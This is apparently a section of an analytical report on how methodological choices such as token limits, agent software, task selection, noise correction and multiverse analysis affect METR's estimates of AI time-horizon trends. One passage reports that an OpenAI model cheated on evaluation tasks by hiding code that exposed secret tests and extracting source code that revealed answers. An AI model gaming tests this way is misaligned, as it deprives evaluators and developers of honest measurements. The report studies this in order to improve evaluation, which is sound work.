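METR's simple agent software may also hold back models that developers have tuned for their own products. One of its defaults, ReAct, just alternates between taking an action and reading the result. METR (2026) compared its defaults with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither commercial agent gave a longer horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. The choice of agent therefore doesn't affect the trend for these two models, but each new generation would need its own test.

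### Token budgets

A limit on tokens is more likely to change the slope of the trend. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per cyber task so that results stay comparable over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their horizons. AISI acknowledges that results under the limit understate what these models can do, and that newer models gain the most from a higher limit.

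AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests, run with the security firm Irregular, of how the token limit affects success. AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and gave the models a tool that condenses their earlier work so they could keep track of it. Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the limit doubled. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also improved, but less than those released in November 2025.

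AISI also finds that tasks that take people longer require more tokens, both in its own suite and in METR's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off long tasks first, and those tasks determine the newest models' horizons.

The largest published effect on a horizon comes from a larger token budget. In Lyptus's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from 2 million to 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent pace of 5.7 months per doubling. If every model gained as much from the larger budget, the doubling time would stay at 5.7 months. If models from early 2024 gained nothing and the newest ones gained the full amount, horizons would have doubled six times in two years instead of 4.2 times, and the doubling time would be about four months. The true doubling time is probably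 between these two figures, and finding it would require rerunning the older models with the larger budget.

Token limits alone don't explain progress. AISI found that, at a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps models completed in its simulated company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6.

A model that runs out of tokens would not necessarily succeed with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its limit on about 81% of the CyBench tasks it failed, but a much larger budget produced almost no additional successes. It was spending tokens without getting closer to a solution. AISI notes that METR's results suggest similar limits to the benefit of extra tokens on some software tasks. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens, which should make the error from token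 limits smaller in its trend than in one measured with a strict cap.

### Runs in which the model cheats

Some models find ways to score without doing the task. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with its ReAct software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

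METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of the three ways of scoring runs with cheating shows what the model could do honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would not have solved the task otherwise, which is sometimes wrong. Counting it as success gives the model credit for a skill the task was not meant to measure. Leaving the runs out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, and it would also bias the result if the model cheats mainly where it can't find a proper solution.

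The treatment of cheating runs has a far larger effect than the choice of success curve. The highest estimate of the model's time horizon is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. From the first GPT-4 to late June 2026, the doubling time is about 158 days with the standard treatment, 117 days without the cheating runs and under 100 days if they count as successes. The choice changes the slope of the trend line as well as its height because the model cheats more than its predecessors did.

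METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used other benchmarks, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but a horizon that METR checks against the trend can't also be independent evidence for the trend. METR also notes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the test conditions are part of the problem.

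### Automatic and holistic scoring

Code can pass automatic tests and still be unfit for use. METR reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

The more passing solutions the reviewers reject, the shorter the horizon becomes. With a slope of 1, rejecting 20% of them at every task length shortens the 50% horizon by 40%, and rejecting 40% shortens it by 80%. If the reviewers reject half, there is no 50% horizon, because the model's success rate stays below 50% on even the shortest tasks.

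A constant rejection rate would shorten all horizons by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. If the rate fell from 40% for older models to 20% for newer ones, horizons under holistic scoring would grow by three times the factor shown on METR's chart, which is about 1.6 more doublings. If developers instead trained newer models mainly to pass automatic tests, the rate could rise, and true progress would be slower than it appears on the chart. We would need holistic scores for several generations of models on the same tasks to tell these cases apart.

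## What happens when several checks are applied at once?

A trend estimate can pass each check separately and still be wrong if the choices behind it bias it in the same direction. Suppose five changes to the method each lower a model's horizon by 10%. Each change is small compared with an uncertainty interval that extends a factor of two either way, but together they lower the horizon by 41%, or about three quarters of a doubling. If each change instead raised or lowered the horizon at random, they would partly cancel, and the combined change would typically be about half as large.

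In its March 2026 review, METR found that most reasonable alternatives to its method lower its estimates of recent models' 50% time horizons.

### Two checks on Claude Opus 4.6

METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes. It falls to 7 hours 11 minutes when only private tasks are used, and to 5 hours 20 minutes when METR also uses SIMEX to correct for noise in the human times. Together, the two changes reduce the estimate by a factor of 2.25, or 1.17 doublings. That is about five months of progress at 131 days per doubling, or about three and a half months at 89 days.

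Lowering only the newest model's time horizon also flattens the trend. The doubling time calculated from two end points, the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, rises from about 138 to 163 days. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, which came out six months apart, it triples from about 104 to 314 days. The doubling time measured over six years would change by only a few days, because one new model has little influence on it.

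These figures are rough because METR combined the two checks only for Opus 4.6. The corrected horizon equals METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, but the newer model may still be better, since the Opus 4.5 estimate includes neither change and both might lower it too.

METR's review contains enough numbers to work out the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 for 16 combinations of choices. The values without noise correction follow from the corrected ones and the percentage changes that METR lists. All are in hours:

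| Success curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise corrected | Private tasks | Private tasks, noise corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

METR's published estimate is the highest of the 16. The lowest is less than half as long.

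The effects of the checks overlap, so multiplying their separate results doesn't predict their combined effect. Applied alone, the shared slope lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 30%, leaving out public tasks lowers it by 40%, and the noise correction lowers it by 36%. Applying these percentage reductions one after another would give a horizon of a little over three hours, but METR's result with all three changes is 5 hours 36 minutes. The estimate is likely sensitive to all three changes for the same reason: the suite has too few long tasks that Opus 4.6 fails, so the point where its success curve crosses 50% is uncertain.

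The overlap also makes it hard to say how much each choice contributes. The noise correction removes 36% of the horizon when applied first, but only 3% when applied after the other two changes.

The two checks move the 80% horizon in opposite directions. Leaving out the public tasks lowers it from 70 to about 51 minutes, and the noise correction then raises it to 61. With the other success curves, it lies between 63 and 71 minutes after both changes, so this measure is much steadier.

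The combined figure of 5 hours 20 minutes is not necessarily a better estimate of the 50% horizon than the published one. The noise correction is meant to remove a known bias, whereas leaving out public tasks helps only if the model had an unfair advantage on them. METR found no sign of such an advantage and thinks the high RE-Bench scores are legitimate. If METR is right, the private-task check discards valid results, and the corrected figure for all tasks, 7 hours 38 minutes, is more sensible. METR warns against relying too much on any of the corrected numbers.

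### METR's joint analysis of a forecast date

METR's original paper also combined several sources of error, but to study a forecast instead of a single horizon. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to the date when a model would reach a one-month horizon. They then altered the data or the method at random 10,000 times for each source of error and recalculated the date each time:

| Source of error | What changes in each draw |
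|---|---|
| Tasks | which tasks are in the suite |
| Runs | which attempts at each task count |
| Models | which models are in the trend |
| Weighting and regularisation | one of ten settings, with or without family weights and with a weaker or stronger penalty on steep slopes |
| Noise in human times | a random factor for every task, based on how much people's times vary |

The paper also combines these sources of uncertainty into one distribution of forecast dates. In the March 2025 version, the middle 80% of that distribution ran from late 2028 to early 2031, with a central estimate of late 2029. In the current version, the central estimate is around mid-2029. Most of the uncertainty came from the limited samples of tasks and runs.

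This kind of simulation combines errors differently from the Opus 4.6 example. Independent random errors partly cancel, so the combined spread is the square root of the sum of the squared spreads. If one source alone gives an interval two years wide and another gives one year, the two together give about 2.2 years. Biases in the same direction don't cancel, so if one delays the date by two years and another by one year, the total delay is three years.

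The simulation contains almost no biases of this second kind. The noise in human times is independent for each task, so it never makes all the long tasks too long relative to the short ones. If the recorded times exaggerate the longest tasks tenfold relative to the shortest, a doubling time of 212 days should be about 265. If o1's horizon stays the same, the eight doublings from there to a one-month horizon would then take about 1.2 years longer, which is more than half the width of the whole interval.

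The regularisation settings also covered too narrow a range. All of them penalised steep slopes far more than METR's current code does, so the analysis could not have revealed the mistake that METR corrected in March 2026. The mistake had little effect for models with horizons of an hour, and testing a wider range in 2025 might also have shown little effect.

The overall distribution also doesn't account for the choice of starting year. Kwa and colleagues simulated the 2024–2025 trend separately and didn't merge the two results into one forecast. In the March 2025 version, the separate simulation put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028, mostly before the overall distribution's interval begins.

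Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to differences between METR's tasks and real work, and they state that the simulation excludes both. The two-year interval therefore describes how well the data determine the past trend on METR's tasks. It is too narrow to serve as a forecast.

*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgement about research experiments with that of human experts, contains a similar analysis with 1,000 draws for each change. Its bootstrap gives a median doubling time of 13.5 months, and 80% of the draws lie between 9.5 and 22.3 months. The medians for the different changes range only from 11.9 to 14.7 months, so any single change in method matters less here than the small sample.

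A separate check in *TasteVal* produced a larger shift. The paper measures progress in two ways, by performance and by how much computing a system needs to match a reference. Cutting the computing budget from 40 to 5 GPU hours shortened the doubling time on the performance measure from 14.6 to 10.5 months, but smaller budgets lengthened the doubling time on the computing measure. A choice that looks cautious for one measure may therefore exaggerate progress on another.

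### What a bootstrap interval covers

In METR's review, reasonable choices generally kept the result within the published interval. This does not show that the choices are harmless, because the interval describes a different kind of error from the bias a choice can introduce, and a bias moves the whole interval along with the estimate.

An interval that extends a factor of two in each direction runs from 6 to 24 hours around an estimate of 12 hours, and from 2 hours 40 minutes to 10 hours 40 minutes around an estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes. If the lower estimate is right, a true horizon of three hours is quite possible, although the first interval excludes it.

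A bootstrap interval describes how the result would vary across random draws from the tasks METR already has. METR explains in its January 2026 note that the lower limit of 1 hour 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 means that 2.5% of the draws gave a shorter horizon because they happened to contain harder tasks.

The pool may differ from the work that a reader cares about, and resampling it can't show how models would do at work it leaves out. For example, none of the tasks involve several rounds of exchange with a person. Similarly, resampling software tasks could not have revealed that horizons for computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. The note acknowledges that the pool has no precise definition. It also acknowledges that METR could bias the selection by mostly writing tasks that current models can't do but might manage in one or two years.

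Each copied task also keeps its recorded human time, even if that time is wrong, and no draw contains a task longer than 30 hours. For the newest models, the upper end of the interval therefore depends mostly on how the success curve is extended beyond the data. The interval can become very wide, which is a useful warning, but its exact upper limit means little.

Even within the existing pool, the bootstrap rarely produces the changes that specific checks make. The five RE-Bench tasks appear to be separate families, so when METR draws 79 families with replacement, all five are missing in only about 0.6% of draws. The private-task check removes all five, along with the public HCAST tasks. A bootstrap draw is extremely unlikely to leave out all of these tasks, but an analyst could reasonably have excluded public tasks from the start.

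### Running every defensible combination

A more systematic approach, called multiverse analysis, is to list the reasonable options for each choice, run every combination, and report all the results. According to *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, Gelman and other researchers introduced the name in 2016, using a published study of women's fertility, relationships and political attitudes as their example. They listed other plausible ways to process the study's data and ran between 120 and 210 combinations.

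Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, developed a similar method with three steps:

1. List every combination of choices that fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't merely duplicate another.
2. Run them all, plot the results from lowest to highest, and mark under each result the choices that produced it.
3. Test whether the results as a whole could have arisen if there were no real effect.

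In the third step, they repeat the whole analysis on data with no real effect, made for example by shuffling the values at random. If the real curve looks like the curves from the shuffled data, the finding is weak, even if some combinations support it.

They tried this on a well-known claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 reasonable combinations of choices, the estimated effect ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Most estimates pointed in the claimed direction, but only 37 did so with statistical significance. Critics had published four letters raising three different objections to the original analysis. The curve showed that changing almost any arbitrary choice made the result non-significant, so readers didn't need to settle those objections.

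The table for Opus 4.6 is a very small multiverse analysis. A larger one for the doubling time would be more useful for showing the full spread of estimates, and the choices that produce each end of it, than for testing whether horizons have grown, which nobody seriously doubts. It would be a large but feasible calculation. METR's usual analysis fits about 300,000 success curves, mostly for the intervals, according to its January note, so 100 combinations of choices would need about 30 million. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random selection of combinations when the full set is too large.

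Rohrer and colleagues warn that if a multiverse includes combinations of choices that answer different questions, the spread of results exaggerates how uncertain any one answer is. How fast horizons have grown since 2019 is a different question from how fast they have grown since 2024. Mixing doubling times of 196 and 89 days in one plot would make the method look unreliable when the pace may have changed. Plotting a separate curve for each period would avoid this.

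The length of the period studied can matter more than any other choice. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025), a multiverse analysis from another field, found that changing this length changed the outcome in 86.3% of combinations. Results varied most for periods shorter than a year. Longer periods gave steadier results but increased the risk that unrelated changes would hide the effect under study. Time-horizon trends involve the same trade-off, because a trend over a short period rests on few models and one over a long period may combine two different rates of progress.

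### Why counting combinations is misleading

The median of the 16 horizons in the table is about seven hours, but this doesn't make seven hours the most likely value. Half the combinations use private tasks only because two of the table's four columns do. Adding three more curves that closely resemble the Weibull curve would shift the median without adding any evidence. Rohrer and colleagues discuss the mistake of reading such frequencies as probabilities as the "illusion of probability". A cautious reader treats each result as possible if its choices are defensible, however often it occurs.

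Combinations that predict new results better should arguably count for more. This is practical for success curves because the prediction tests by METR and by Nguyen and Fithian both favoured the shared slope over METR's original curve. Using only the shared slope narrows the range in the table from 5.2–12.0 hours to 5.6–8.4 hours.

Giving the shared slope extra weight has a smaller effect. With all tasks and no noise correction, the geometric mean of the four curves is 10.6 hours if they count equally and 9.8 hours if the shared slope gets half the weight. The evidence supports favoring the shared slope, but any specific weights would be somewhat arbitrary because several other curves predicted nearly as well.

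We can't use predictive accuracy to settle the choices that matter most here. It is useful for comparing curves on the same tasks, but not for deciding whether the public tasks belong in the suite. We also can't use it to check the noise correction directly, because nobody knows the true human times.

If analysts use the same data to select the curve that predicts best and to calculate its interval, the interval does not account for the chance that they selected the wrong curve. They can reduce this problem by repeating the selection within every bootstrap draw, so that the interval includes draws in which another curve predicts best.

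### Choosing checks after seeing the results

With enough checks to choose from, an analyst can find a combination that supports almost any view of a single model. The two checks applied to Opus 4.6 both lower its 50% horizon, but others would raise it. For example, METR estimates that using the arithmetic mean of people's times would lengthen those times by about 25%. If that increase applied to every task, the published horizon would rise to 15 hours and the doubly corrected one would rise from 5 hours 20 minutes to 6 hours 40 minutes. Reporting only 15 hours would give a very different impression from reporting only 5 hours 20 minutes, although each change has a reasonable argument behind it.

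Kwa and colleagues state that they used many of the original robustness checks to decide how to do the final analysis, and that they ran the checks on a slightly earlier version of it. This is normal in exploratory research, but it makes the agreement between the checks and the final result weaker evidence of robustness than if they had fixed the method first.

Running a multiverse doesn't remove this freedom, since researchers still choose which analyses to include and might not publish a multiverse that undermines their conclusion. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that analysed the same three data sets on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. The first concluded that any association was small. The second disagreed with some of the first team's choices, ran its own specification curve, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being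 among girls.

Simonsohn and colleagues propose that researchers commit in advance to the whole set of combinations. For time horizons, METR could publish its list of checks before testing the next model, then apply every combination to both old and new models. That would prevent anyone from choosing checks because of their effect on the newest model. People could still disagree about the list, but they would have to do so before knowing which options made progress look faster.
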